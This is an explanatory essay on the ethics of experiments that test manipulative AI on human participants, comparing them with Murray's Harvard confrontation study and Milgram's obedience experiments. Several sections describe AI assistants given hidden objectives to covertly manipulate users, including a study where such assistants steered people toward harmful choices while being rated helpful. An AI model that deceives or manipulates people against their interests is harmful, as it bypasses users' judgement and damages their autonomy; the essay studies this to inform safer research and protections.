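# Lessons from deceptive psychology experiments for testing manipulative AI on human participants

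## What is a study of manipulative AI on human participants?

In a study of manipulative AI, people talk with an AI system that researchers have told to manipulate them or expect to manipulate them unprompted. The researchers want to measure how much the conversation changes what people believe or do. University groups and AI companies now run these experiments, mostly online with paid volunteers, and often tell participants only afterwards what the AI was trying to achieve.

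A typical session might go like this. Dana, who earns some money by taking part in online research, signs up to try a new investment assistant. On the first screen she reads that she will chat with an AI, that the researchers will store the conversation, and that she can stop whenever she likes. She then gets an imaginary £1,000 to divide between a steady fund that tracks large companies and a volatile fund that buys young technology firms. She puts £600 into the steady fund and £400 into the volatile one.

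Next she talks the choice over with a chatbot. The researchers have given it instructions, which she cannot see, to get her to move her money into the volatile fund. The chatbot asks about her plans, praises her answers and says that people her age who play safe tend to regret it. It mentions twice that chances like this do not last. After six exchanges, Dana divides the money again, puts £700 into the volatile fund, and stakes a real £1 bonus on the result. On the last page, the researchers tell her that the investment platform and both funds do not exist, that nobody invested her bonus, and that they had instructed the chatbot to push her.

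Dana is invented, but her session follows the outline of a finance task that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues devised at Google DeepMind for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

### The vocabulary of research on people

Dana is a participant because she agreed to take part, even though she did not know everything about the study. If she had texted the chatbot's tip to her brother halfway through and he had acted on it, he would have been a bystander, someone affected by a study they never agreed to take part in.

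Dana's click on the first screen represents informed consent, which means agreeing to take part after learning what a study involves and its risks. Her consent was only partly informed, because nobody had told her about the chatbot's instructions.

Before any of this happens, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, should review the plan. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists whose institution requires approval must describe their research accurately and get that approval before they start, according to Texas State University's *Research Ethics*.

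A committee considers, among other things, whether the study carries more than minimal risk. Under *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no more likely and no greater than what people encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Daily life includes advertisements and pushy salespeople, so it is not obvious whether Dana's chatbot poses more than minimal risk.

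The last page a participant reads is the debriefing. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a definition of debriefing as telling people the experiment's real purpose and removing any harmful effects of the deception. It also reproduces a 1982 principle of the American Psychological Association that lets researchers delay or withhold the truth for scientific or humane reasons, but then holds them responsible for making sure the participant comes to no harm.

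Dana's session has no confederate, meaning a member of the research team who poses as an ordinary participant. Social psychologists have long relied on confederates because they often want to see how people respond to someone else's odd behaviour. A sample debriefing from JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of laboratory methods, gives the usual justification for deceiving participants, which is that people who knew the hypothesis might behave unnaturally, trying to do what they thought the experimenter expected.

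### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Whether the chatbot wronged Dana depends on how it influenced her. The DeepMind task uses definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). There, persuasion covers influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats or incentives that nobody could withstand. One kind of persuasion is rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Another is manipulation, which exploits biases in people's thinking or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken their control over their own decisions.

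A chatbot that shows Dana how the volatile fund did in good years and bad ones is persuading her rationally. Manipulation gets round her reasoning and gives it nothing to weigh. People lean on mental short cuts, which psychologists call heuristics, and these produce predictable errors. A loss, for example, weighs more heavily on most people than a gain of the same size. A chatbot can use that by describing every pound in the steady fund as a pound of lost growth. (Experimental psychologists also say "manipulation" for any change they make on purpose between one group of participants and another, which is a different matter.)

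Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, for example by lying about a closing date. El-Sayed and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation that plays on someone's guilt or loneliness need not be deceptive, since every sentence may be true.

Simon (2026) uses the words differently in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserving "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treating manipulation as something quite different. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it affects how we interpret results, because an experiment that shows an AI is persuasive may have found manipulation, good arguments, or both. Real conversations tend to mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. When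 Dana moves another £300 into the volatile fund, nobody can say how much argument and pressure each contributed to the decision.

### Process harm and outcome harm

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of harm from influence. Outcome harm comes from the results of the influence, such as when Dana loses money or goes home with a false belief about investing. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages her autonomy whatever she chooses.

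On this view, rational persuasion causes no process harm, though it can still cause outcome harm. Similarly, someone might have excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. Manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm. If the chatbot had frightened Dana into choosing the better fund, it would have manipulated her even though she benefited.

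Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it is wrong in itself but other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong. The ethics of these studies depends largely on whether they do. Researchers can keep outcome harm small by using made-up funds, a bonus that nobody really invests, and a correction at the end. Process harm is harder to avoid, because a chatbot that works as intended bypasses the participant's judgement, and a debriefing cannot undo that. Anyone who defends such a study therefore has to argue that the knowledge gained outweighs the wrong, or that the wrong is slight when a person has signed up for an experiment with pretend money. Both positions are reasonable, but neither follows from the participant having lost nothing.

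### Two deceptions in one session

Dana believed two false things. The researchers told her she was testing an investment product, and the chatbot behaved like a helper, so she thought it was there to help her. The researchers' deception is about the study, and the AI's deception happens inside it. The two are easy to confuse because the same people are responsible for both and the same debriefing ends both.

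In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could manipulate 233 participants, whom they told that the study was about personalised AI-assisted decision-making. Some participants got an assistant whose instructions awarded it 100 points for getting the person to choose one particular harmful option, 50 points for any other harmful option, and nothing for the best one. In scenarios about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with this assistant and in 12.8% with a neutral one. Few seem to have suspected anything, since 86.4% found the manipulative assistant helpful in these scenarios, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one.

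Researchers can deceive participants only by leaving something out. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants learned from the consent form that the chatbot would imitate a human and that others might analyse their conversations. The researchers withheld the chatbot's conversational strategies so that participants would behave naturally, then disclosed them in stages during a later interview.

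Giving up the AI's deception is harder, partly for a conceptual reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as the covert pursuit of an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By that definition, a chatbot that announces its aim is advocating rather than manipulating. However, some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be covert, so the definition alone does not settle whether a study of manipulative AI needs the AI to deceive.

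Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 participants seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface built into the chat flagged manipulative tactics in the AI's messages as they appeared and named the incentive behind them. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than those of participants without the interface. Smith and colleagues built the interface to protect users, not to test research methods, but the result suggests that a manipulation experiment would lose most of its effect if participants knew what the AI was trying to do. A single warning on a consent form would probably reduce the effect less than an interface that flags tactics throughout the conversation, but we can't estimate how much less from the 78% figure.

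So the experiment is meant to measure the AI's deception. Researchers could drop the cover story about a new investment product and still have a study of manipulation. If they made the chatbot disclose its instructions, they would be studying how people handle an openly biased adviser. That is useful, but it does not show how people fare against an adviser that hides its bias.

### Why developers and governments want such tests

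Developers and governments worry about manipulative AI being used on people who never volunteered for a study. Simon lists the fears: politicians who steer votes, swindlers who talk people out of their money, recruitment into cults, and advice that damages health. Sabour and colleagues found that an assistant given only a hidden objective did about as much damage as one also given a list of established psychological tactics, which suggests that a would-be manipulator needs little expertise.

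Several AI companies now address manipulation, or something close to it, in the documents they publish alongside new models. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments partly for these documents, and Google reported early results when it released Gemini 3 Pro. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities where this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, and regulators can hardly apply that rule without evidence of how a system affects people. In Britain, researchers from the government's AI Security Institute worked on what Simon calls probably the largest public study of AI persuasion. More than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 different models, and their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. The study measured persuasion in general, and the models that gave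 the most facts were the most persuasive, so the results are not evidence of manipulation in particular.

Testing on people is slow and expensive. Researchers can more cheaply scan a model's replies for manipulative tactics or have a second AI play the user, though Akbulut and colleagues doubt that simulated users are realistic enough. Scanning can also flag replies that change nobody's mind and miss replies that do. Shen and colleagues recorded the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after a conversation with an AI adviser, then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

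Human experiments have their own limit, which is ethical. The European ban concerns significant harm, but Akbulut and colleagues hold that researchers may not inflict real harm on participants to measure it. They instead use low stakes and treat the results as a sign of larger risks. We don't know whether someone who moves pretend money after a short chat would also hand over her savings. Simon has a different doubt, which is that paid participants have already agreed to listen, while outside the laboratory the hard part is getting anyone's attention.

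### Why old psychology experiments are evidence

Psychologists faced the problem of deceiving people for research long before chatbots existed. Around 1960, Henry Murray's team at Harvard misled students about a stressful confrontation to study their reactions. Soon afterwards, Stanley Milgram at Yale convinced participants they were giving electric shocks to a stranger, who was actually a confederate. Other researchers watched or tested people who did not know they were being studied.

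Milgram's experiment, like Dana's session, had two layers of deception. The researcher gave a false account of the study, and a confederate played a part within it. In manipulative AI studies, the chatbot has the confederate's role. The old experiments are valuable because people have had decades to ask the participants how they felt afterwards, argue over whether the debriefings worked, and write rules in response. Manipulative AI studies have no such record yet, and Sabour and colleagues leave the long-term effects of AI influence to future work.

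The comparison has limits. A confederate mostly keeps to a script, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that generative AI can adjust its approach to each reply, influence a person in steps too small to notice, and hold far more conversations than humans could review. An experimenter in 1961 could see a participant sweating and stop the session. An online study can run many conversations at once, and perhaps nobody will read them until the participants have left.

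## What did Henry Murray's team do to Harvard students, and did it harm them?

From autumn 1959 to spring 1962, the psychologist Henry Murray and his colleagues at Harvard studied 22 undergraduates for about 200 hours each. In the second year, they sat each student in front of a film camera, attached electrodes to him, and had a lawyer attack his beliefs until he grew angry. One of the students was Theodore Kaczynski, later known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995.

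Most popular accounts of the study go back to an Atlantic article, *Harvard and the Making of the Unabomber* (Chase, 2000). Chase, a former philosophy professor, corresponded with Kaczynski, interviewed several of Murray's assistants and read much of the archive. Murray had described the study himself in a 1963 paper, *Studies of Stressful Interpersonal Disputations*. Chase quotes the paper but disputes what it says about whom the students expected to meet.

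### Recruitment

Murray had run a similar interrogation before and knew that it could distress people. During the Second World War he worked for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American intelligence agency that preceded the CIA, and helped devise tests for its recruits. In one test, a candidate entered a dark basement room and sat facing a spotlight while an interrogator questioned him, gently at first and then with sarcasm and shouting. Some candidates could not face it. In their 1948 report on the tests, Murray and his colleagues described one man who said he couldn't go through with it. The director later found him sobbing on his bed.

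After the war Murray went back to studying the personalities of Harvard students. By spring 1959 he was planning the last and largest of these projects. According to his notes, the team would give questionnaires to about 80 second-year students and choose 25 to follow for three years, including some with extremely high scores and some with extremely low scores on each scale.

The recruiters told students very little about what they were joining. They asked whether the students would help with "certain psychological problems" by taking part in experiments and tests, for about two hours a week through the academic year, at the college's usual hourly rate. The question did not mention a camera, electrodes or a hostile opponent, so a student who said yes had hardly given informed consent. Chase points out that the wartime recruits must at least have known that rough questioning could be part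 of the job.

It is unclear why the students stayed for three years. Some of Murray's former assistants told Chase that they had wondered about this too. Chase guesses that the students' motives were money, loneliness, an interest in science, and a wish for reassurance about their mental health. Kaczynski later said that he had been "pressured into participating".

### The confrontation

The team began by interviewing each student about his hopes and having him write an autobiography that covered toilet training, masturbation and erotic fantasies. They gave him dozens of tests, including inkblots, finger painting and a food-preference inventory. He also had a month to write a short statement of his philosophy of life and the principles he lived by or hoped to live by.

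When he handed it in, the researchers told him that he would debate it with someone in a day or two. According to Murray's paper, they described this person as "a talented young lawyer", but Chase maintains that the students expected another student. The recollections Chase quotes don't settle which account is right, since one man remembered only that he had expected a discussion, and another called his opponent "the young lawyer".

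The difference affects how badly the researchers misled the students. In Chase's account, the lawyer was a confederate posing as a fellow participant. In Murray's, he came openly as a lawyer and hid only his instructions, much as Dana's chatbot did. A student who expected a lawyer might have prepared for hard questions. But in both accounts, the students did not know that the researchers had told the lawyer to upset them as much as possible.

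The student sat in a brightly lit room facing a one-way mirror while a camera filmed him through a hole in the wall. Electrodes measured his heartbeat and breathing. The lawyer then criticized the ideas in the student's essay, in attacks that Murray called "vehement, sweeping, and personally abusive". According to Forrest Robinson, Murray's biographer, the students invariably became frustrated and eventually openly angry.

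A student code-named Cringle in the archive said afterwards that the electrodes made him feel as if someone were strapping him into an electric chair, and that he grew hotter and angrier as the attack went on. Another, code-named Trump, wanted to ask the lawyer to step outside, but felt that he couldn't because of the electrodes and film being used to measure his anger.

Over the following year the team called each student back for several interviews, and sometimes played him the film and asked him to comment. In his paper, Murray asks the reader to imagine being the student and warns that he will see himself grimacing and failing to finish his sentences. Murray's team used these meetings to collect more data, whereas a researcher today would use them for debriefing. Chase writes that it never became clear what the "certain psychological problems" were. In the final year Murray let his graduate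 assistants use the same students for their own projects.

### How much harm did it do?

The experiment clearly distressed the students at the time, as the team intended. In notes from March 1959, Murray wrote that the research concentrated on "degree of anxiety and disintegration" and aimed to predict how each student would react under stress.

Lasting harm is harder to establish. Chase quotes five participants who described the confrontation about 25 years later. Drill remembered being startled by the lawyer's venom and answering with rage. Locust remembered feeling helpless and thinking the researchers had deceived him. Cringle recalled anger and embarrassment, and Hinge had hated having his movements and sounds recorded. Ives gave a much milder account, writing to Murray that the lawyer had been surprisingly hostile, that they had argued about the nature of love and talked about *War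 and Peace*, and that he had not enjoyed it.

These memories are striking after a quarter of a century, and they support Chase's claim that the study deeply affected some of the men. But a vivid memory of an insult doesn't show that the insult damaged someone. We also don't know how typical the five were, because the other 17 may have had nothing to report or may have preferred not to think about it. Soon after Chase's article appeared, The Harvard Crimson's *Murray Center Seals Kaczynski Data* said that the study had left some participants "scarred for life", but these recollections don't support a claim that strong.

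The team had tested the students thoroughly before the confrontation, so it could fairly easily have found out more about whether the study harmed them by repeating some of the tests a few years later and comparing the results with those of classmates who had not taken part. Without that comparison, we can say only that the study caused intense distress on the day and that at least a few men still resented it in middle age.

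### Did the study help to make the Unabomber?

Chase begins with evidence that Kaczynski was well when he arrived at Harvard. A university doctor who examined him as a new student called him "exceedingly stable". In the first year of Murray's study, he took the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. In 1998 his lawyers sent his answers and those of other participants to Bertram Karon, a testing expert, who did not know who had written which. On scales from 0 (no sign of illness) to 10 (most severe), Karon gave Kaczynski 0 for schizotypy, a pattern of traits related to schizophrenia, and 2 for psychopathy.

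Sally Johnson, the psychiatrist who examined Kaczynski for the court in 1998, reported that during his college years he began to have nightmares and fantasies of revenge. He came to believe that society used psychological controls to make people conform. Chase thinks this belief was reasonable in a young man whom psychologists had just deceived and abused, and that it later fed the theory he used to justify his bombings. One of Murray's research associates, Kaczynski's school counsellor and an old friend of Kaczynski's father all thought the study could have been a turning point.

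Chase does not claim to have proved any of this, and writes that the effect on Kaczynski is unknown, partly because he could not read the most relevant records. The Murray Research Center at Radcliffe, which held the archive, let him see the study's files under code names but withheld Kaczynski's, because some journalists already knew that his code name was "Lawful". The centre's director then told The Harvard Crimson that the centre had permanently removed the file because it could no longer protect Kaczynski's confidentiality. The file might show whether the confrontation upset Kaczynski more than it upset the other students, but it is unlikely to explain why he posted bombs many years later.

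Even without the file, the argument has weak points. Chase compares a blind reading of a test from the start of the study with a psychiatrist's account of Kaczynski's college years, which she put together more than three decades later, partly from what he told her. Nobody gave him the same test again at the end of the study. Chase also assumes that Kaczynski was healthy beforehand, to attribute the change to the study, and unusually vulnerable, to explain why he changed so much. Both could be true, since he was younger and poorer than most of the group, but the evidence for one doesn't support the other.

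Chase reports no violence by any of the other 21 students. The study could still have contributed to Kaczynski's violence, because the same experience can badly harm one person and only annoy another. But the explanation must also include something particular to him, and there are plenty of candidates. He had skipped two years of school, and by the time he finished he felt that many of his classmates regarded him as a freak. Chase writes that he had been angry since junior high school. Johnson gave a provisional diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, which Chase rejects. If she was right, his troubles could have begun at Harvard even without Murray's study, because schizophrenia often first appears at about that age.

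Chase blames Harvard's curriculum as well as the experiment. Much of his article is about the compulsory general education courses, whose reading lists taught students that technology threatened civilisation and that morality had no rational basis. The same courses are central to his later book, according to The Harvard Crimson's *When Kaczynski Wore Crimson*. But Chase (2000) left them out of *A lesson in hate*, the shortened version of the article he wrote for The Guardian. That version presents the experiment as almost the only thing that happened to Kaczynski at Harvard, which is the story most people now know.

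Kaczynski called the study the worst experience of his life, according to *What Happened to the Unabomber at Harvard* (2018), published by the History Channel. He also said that he resented Murray's team, mainly for invading his privacy, but was "quite confident" that the study had no significant effect on the course of his life. Both statements could be true, since a terrible experience need not change what someone goes on to do. But he had a strong motive to deny that the study had shaped him, because he wanted people to take his ideas seriously and had fought his own lawyers to stop them from presenting him as mentally ill.

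The study may have strengthened a suspicion of psychologists and institutions that Kaczynski would have developed anyway, or it may have had no such effect. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim in either direction.

### Was it part of MKUltra?

Many retellings add that the CIA was behind the study. Some link it to MKUltra, a secret CIA programme that looked for ways to control people's minds, sometimes with drugs such as LSD. CounterPunch's *The Unabomber, the CIA and LSD* (2023) states that the agency sponsored the experiments in which Kaczynski took part. When Kaczynski died in 2023, the Washington Post ran an article headlined *Death of Unabomber returns spotlight to Harvard mind-control study*. An extract on the history site Bunk says that the CIA backed the study and that it was "widely reported" to belong to MKUltra.

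The evidence for a CIA connection is thin, although the claim has been widely reported. Chase looked for a connection and found only circumstantial signs of one. The confrontation resembled the wartime interrogation test, Murray had worked for the CIA's predecessor, and nobody could say clearly what the study was for. Chase also cites Murray's proposal to do research for the navy, but it concerned the selection of officers, and Murray sent it to the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, in 1948, more than a decade before the study began. A simpler explanation for the resemblance to the wartime test is that Murray helped to design both and reused a method he knew.

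The LSD story has a similar basis. Murray supported Timothy Leary's research at Harvard on psilocybin, the active ingredient of hallucinogenic mushrooms, and took the drug himself. A former colleague, Edwin Shneidman, told The Harvard Crimson that Murray had done research involving LSD while at Harvard. But Kaczynski did not believe that anyone had given him LSD, and Chase found no sign of it in this study after what he calls exhaustive research.

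Deadline Detroit likewise finds no evidence of a link between Murray's studies and MKUltra. The CIA destroyed most of the programme's files in 1973, so the lack of a document cannot completely rule out a link, but stating it as fact goes beyond what is known. Proof of CIA funding would add another culprit but would not change what the students went through.

### What was wrong with the design

The argument about Kaczynski has drawn attention away from faults that would matter if he had never made a bomb.

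The researchers asked the students to write candidly about themselves, then gave the essays to a lawyer whose job was to hurt them. Locust remembered that the lawyer insulted him for opinions in his essay that he had never meant to debate. An attack on a person's deepest convictions is hard to shrug off, particularly when he has just written them down with care. A chatbot that knows a user's history could make the same kind of attack on a great many people. Nothing in Chase's account suggests that the lawyer also used the sexual and childhood material in the autobiographies, but the team had it, and the students had no say in who read it.

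The researchers could have used the same information to protect the students. By the time of the confrontation, they had a detailed picture of each student's state of mind, and some of it was alarming. Naisfield had told them that he saw no purpose in being alive. They described another student as distressed, depressed, confused and "extremely alienated". The team is not known to have excused any student from the confrontation because he seemed fragile, and it had originally planned to seek out people with extreme scores. Kaczynski was 17 when the study began and probably 18 when he faced the lawyer. Chase thinks the researchers missed how vulnerable he was, although they had more information about him than almost anyone else did.

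Murray may not have needed to deceive his students. Some of the wartime recruits broke down even though they expected rough treatment, so he could probably have warned the students that the debate would be hostile and still measured plenty of stress. A test of hidden manipulation is different, because it becomes much less informative once participants know what to look for.

It is also unclear what the study achieved by distressing the students. Kenneth Keniston, one of the assistants, told Chase that he wasn't sure what the goals had been. Ross Neissuler, a participant, recalled that the study "never seemed to have any particular application". In the Guardian version, Chase quotes Murray calling the results raw data, meaningless as they stood, and wondering whether the man-hours spent far outweighed any possible gain in knowledge. In that passage, Murray considered the researchers' time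 but not the effect on the students. Many years later, Alden Wessman, another former associate, told Chase that the team had kept taking from the students, and wondered what the students had got back.

Chase himself says the study was acceptable by the standards of its day. Murray described the confrontation to specialists in a 1963 paper, but it caused no public scandal. According to The Harvard Crimson, the press did not suggest that Harvard might have created the Unabomber even when Kaczynski's arrest was front-page news in the mid-1990s. The study became widely known only around 2000, so it cannot have prompted the rules on human research that the United States adopted in the 1970s.

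## What happened to the participants in Milgram's obedience experiments?

Stanley Milgram's experiments, unlike Murray's, drew strong criticism within a year of the first paper. Between August 1961 and May 1962, about 800 people gave fake electric shocks in his study. Many of them became extremely upset, and most went home still thinking they had hurt someone.

### The cover story and the machine

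*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described the first version of the experiment. Forty men aged 20 to 50, among them postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers, answered a newspaper advertisement or a letter about a study of memory and learning. Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

At the laboratory, the participant met a stern man in a grey technician's coat, who acted as the experimenter but was really a biology teacher. He also met a likeable 47-year-old accountant, a confederate posing as a second volunteer. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and asked the participant and the accountant to draw slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always got that role but thought it was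 by chance.

He then watched the experimenter strap the accountant into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist. He himself sat in front of a shock generator with 30 switches, which went from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked "XXX". To convince him that the machine worked, the experimenter gave him a real 45-volt shock from a battery.

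The participant's job was to test the learner's memory for word pairs and punish each mistake with a shock one switch higher than the last. The learner followed a schedule of about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a mistake. The learner pounded once more at 315 volts and made no sound after that.

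Milgram gave the experimenter four "prods" to use when a participant hesitated. The experimenter began with "Please continue". Next he said that the experiment required the participant to continue, then that continuing was "absolutely essential", and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the participant still refused, the session ended. If the participant continued but balked again later, the experimenter went back to the first prod. When a participant objected that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter told him that he had to go on whether the learner liked it or not.

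Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment. In the best known, the learner mentions a heart condition beforehand, and the participant hears his recorded voice through the wall. Milgram's 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* describes a grunt at 75 volts, a demand to be let out at 150 and an agonised scream at 285.

### How far they went, and in what state

Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict the result. On average they thought about 1% of people would go to 450 volts, and the highest estimate was 3%. Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) did. None of the others stopped before 300 volts, when the learner first pounded on the wall. The version with the heart condition produced the same percentage.

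Milgram reported that participants sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and he called these reactions typical. Fourteen of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, which in three of them became uncontrollable seizures. One man, a 46-year-old encyclopaedia salesman, convulsed so violently that the team stopped the session. An observer watched a confident businessman turn into "a twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. The man muttered that they should stop, but he obeyed to the end. Some participants stayed calm throughout.

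Murray's students suffered because a lawyer attacked them, and they could think badly of him. Milgram's participants suffered because of what they thought they were doing to someone else. That may be harder to leave behind after the experiment, because those who obeyed had reason to think badly of themselves.

In a passage headed "Interview and dehoax", Milgram wrote that his team interviewed the participants afterwards, arranged a friendly reconciliation with the learner, and tried to make sure everyone left in a state of well-being. Most readers took this to mean that the participants were told the truth before they left.

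### Baumrind's objection and Milgram's reply

The psychologist Diana Baumrind thought that Milgram had failed his volunteers. In *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, Baumrind (1964) argued that participants have the right to expect a psychologist to care about their welfare and to have the skill to act on that concern. She thought the most harmful procedures in the long run were probably those that made people lose their dignity, self-esteem and trust in authority. She also wondered how a short talk afterwards could have removed the kind of distress Milgram had reported.

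People in an unfamiliar laboratory rely on the experimenter to tell them what is safe and normal, and Milgram's experimenter used that reliance to keep participants at the shock machine. This objection holds whether or not anyone had a breakdown later. Baumrind made much the same case fifty years later, and according to *Baumrind’s Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2013), her complaints by then included the destructive obedience of Milgram's own staff, who had watched participants shake and told them to go on.

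Milgram replied the same year that he had not expected such extreme tension, and that Baumrind was confusing an unforeseen outcome with the procedure. His claim that he had not expected the tension could be true only of the earliest trials, which his students ran in late 1960. In January 1961 he told the National Science Foundation, the government agency that later funded the work, that participants in those trials had shown "extreme tension". Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, concludes that Milgram lied to Baumrind. His answer was at least misleading, because he knew what to expect before the first official session and continued the experiments for almost ten months after it.

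Milgram also suggested that his results bothered people more than his methods did, and asked whether anyone would have objected if every participant had stopped at "slight shock". Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study*, a textbook extract, gives this as his main defence. He was probably right that the disturbing results made his critics angrier. But if everyone had stopped that early, hardly anyone would have trembled or convulsed, so critics would also have had much less harm to object to.

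Milgram also answered criticism with evidence about how the participants had fared. In a questionnaire he sent them, 84% of those who replied said they were glad to have taken part, and 1.3% said they were sorry. A psychiatrist also interviewed some of the participants and, according to Milgram, found no sign of lasting harm. This was an unusually serious follow-up effort for the time.

### What participants learned on the day

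Milgram's papers at Yale became available to researchers around the mid-1990s. Gina Perry, an Australian writer, spent four years studying them and interviewing former participants. According to Brannigan, a sociologist who reviewed her book, she became interested after hearing about participants in a repeat of the experiment at La Trobe University in Melbourne, some of whom reported lasting trauma.

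Perry found that about 600 participants, three-quarters of the total, left the laboratory thinking that they had really shocked a man. Most of them got the full story only in July 1962, when Milgram posted them a report on the study. By then, the earliest participants had waited nearly a year. *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram’s obedience experiments in introductory social psychology* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015), a study of textbooks, summarises her evidence.

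On the day, the experimenter usually told participants a second false story, that the machine's labels were meant for mice and small rats, so the learner had been in less pain than it seemed. Milgram feared that word would spread around New Haven that the shocks were fake and ruin the later sessions. The methodological problem was real, but he solved it to the participants' detriment and then published a description that hid what he had done. Only the last few versions of the experiment, run when few sessions remained to protect, ended with an honest explanation.

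The second story did not reassure everyone. One man checked the death notices in the local newspaper for at least two weeks to see whether he had helped kill the learner. According to *Beyond the Shock Machine*, Truthdig's review of Perry's book, another wrote that when the learner stopped responding, "I really believed the man was probably dead". The harm to these people included weeks or months of worry that a few honest sentences could have prevented.

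Researchers found other facts in the archive that Milgram had left out or played down. He did not screen participants medically, although Herbert Winer, a Yale professor who had taken part, told him the strain was dangerous for people who had not been examined by a doctor. Another participant later wrote to Milgram that he had had a mild heart attack since the experiment and that his doctor had told him to avoid tension. Nobody can say whether the experiment contributed to the heart attack. All participants signed a release form for Yale, and Milgram noted privately that its purpose was "to protect us against legal claims".

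The experimenter also departed from his script. He invented new prods, and in one version he sometimes left the room, pretended to check on the learner, and came back to say the learner was willing to continue. He urged one woman 26 times to go on. Milgram's published rules allowed the experimenter to repeat the four prods whenever someone balked, so the number alone does not prove that he broke them. But a participant who has refused a dozen times has plainly withdrawn consent, and the experimenter kept pressing her to continue.

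Milgram never published one version of the experiment. He asked 20 men each to bring a friend, neighbour or relative, then took the learner in each pair aside, told him the shocks were fake and coached him to cry out. Only 15% of the teachers went to the end. All three teachers paired with relatives, including a father paired with his son, refused to finish. When another man did finish, Milgram proposed telling the learner that his friend had known all along that the shocks were fake. Researchers could explain in a debriefing that nobody had received a shock, but the learner would still know that his friend had been willing to give him one.

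Perry's account has limits. Gibson, in *Developing psychology’s archival sensibilities*, warns against treating archives as a plain record of what happened, since someone had to record, keep and interpret everything in them. This is a good reason to treat single remarks with care, but it does little to defend the claim that participants were promptly and honestly debriefed, because tapes, questionnaires and later conversations with the psychiatrist all contradict it. The mistake has persisted, and course material from the Open University tells students that the researchers revealed the study's true purpose immediately afterwards.

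### What the 84% can show

Because the debriefing was delayed, hundreds of participants received the follow-up survey in the same post as the news that they had hurt nobody. Some of the gladness they reported was presumably relief. The survey recorded how they looked back on the study once they knew the truth, and it is weak evidence of how they had felt in the months before.

Milgram reported that 92% of participants returned the form, so non-response is a smaller problem than one might expect, though the people most upset could still be among the missing 8%. In a study of this size, the 1.3% who regretted taking part are about ten people, which matters if their regret was severe. An average can look excellent even when a few participants do very badly, and in research on stress those few matter most.

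It also matters that participants were answering Milgram, who had run the study, had just explained its importance to them and plainly hoped they would approve. The psychiatrist was more independent, but he saw only some of the participants. Yale had insisted on hiring him, at least partly to protect its reputation, and Milgram used his interviews with them to collect more data.

Participants may also have wanted to justify what they had done. A man who had pressed the last switch could see himself as someone who tortured a stranger for $4.50 or as someone who helped with important science. The second view is much easier to live with, but it requires the experiment to have been worthwhile. A man who refused had a different reason to be glad, because the study had shown him at his best, and both men could have answered the form honestly.

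The survey makes it hard to claim that Milgram left most of his participants bitter or visibly damaged, but it doesn't show that nobody came to harm. Milgram had no measurements from before the sessions and no comparison group, and participants who were glad to have taken part could still have been harmed. In Sabour and colleagues' study, for example, most participants found their manipulative assistant helpful. Later approval also can't replace consent, since participants gave it only after the risk had passed.

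### Did they believe the shocks were real?

If participants saw through the trick, they had less to feel guilty about, but Milgram also learned less about obedience. Martin Orne and Charles Holland raised this doubt in 1968, arguing that people would assume Yale would not let anyone come to serious harm. Milgram answered that 80% of participants had said they believed the shocks were certainly or probably real. About 24% of all participants answered "probably", so roughly 56% fully believed it.

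Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared participants who believed they were causing pain with those who doubted it in each version of the experiment, but Milgram did not publish the analysis. Perry, Augustine Brannigan, Richard Wanner and Henderikus Stam re-examined it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2020). In 18 of 23 versions, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. Perry told PsyPost, in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. She and her colleagues conclude that participants were making commonsense judgements about a suspicious situation rather than obeying blindly.

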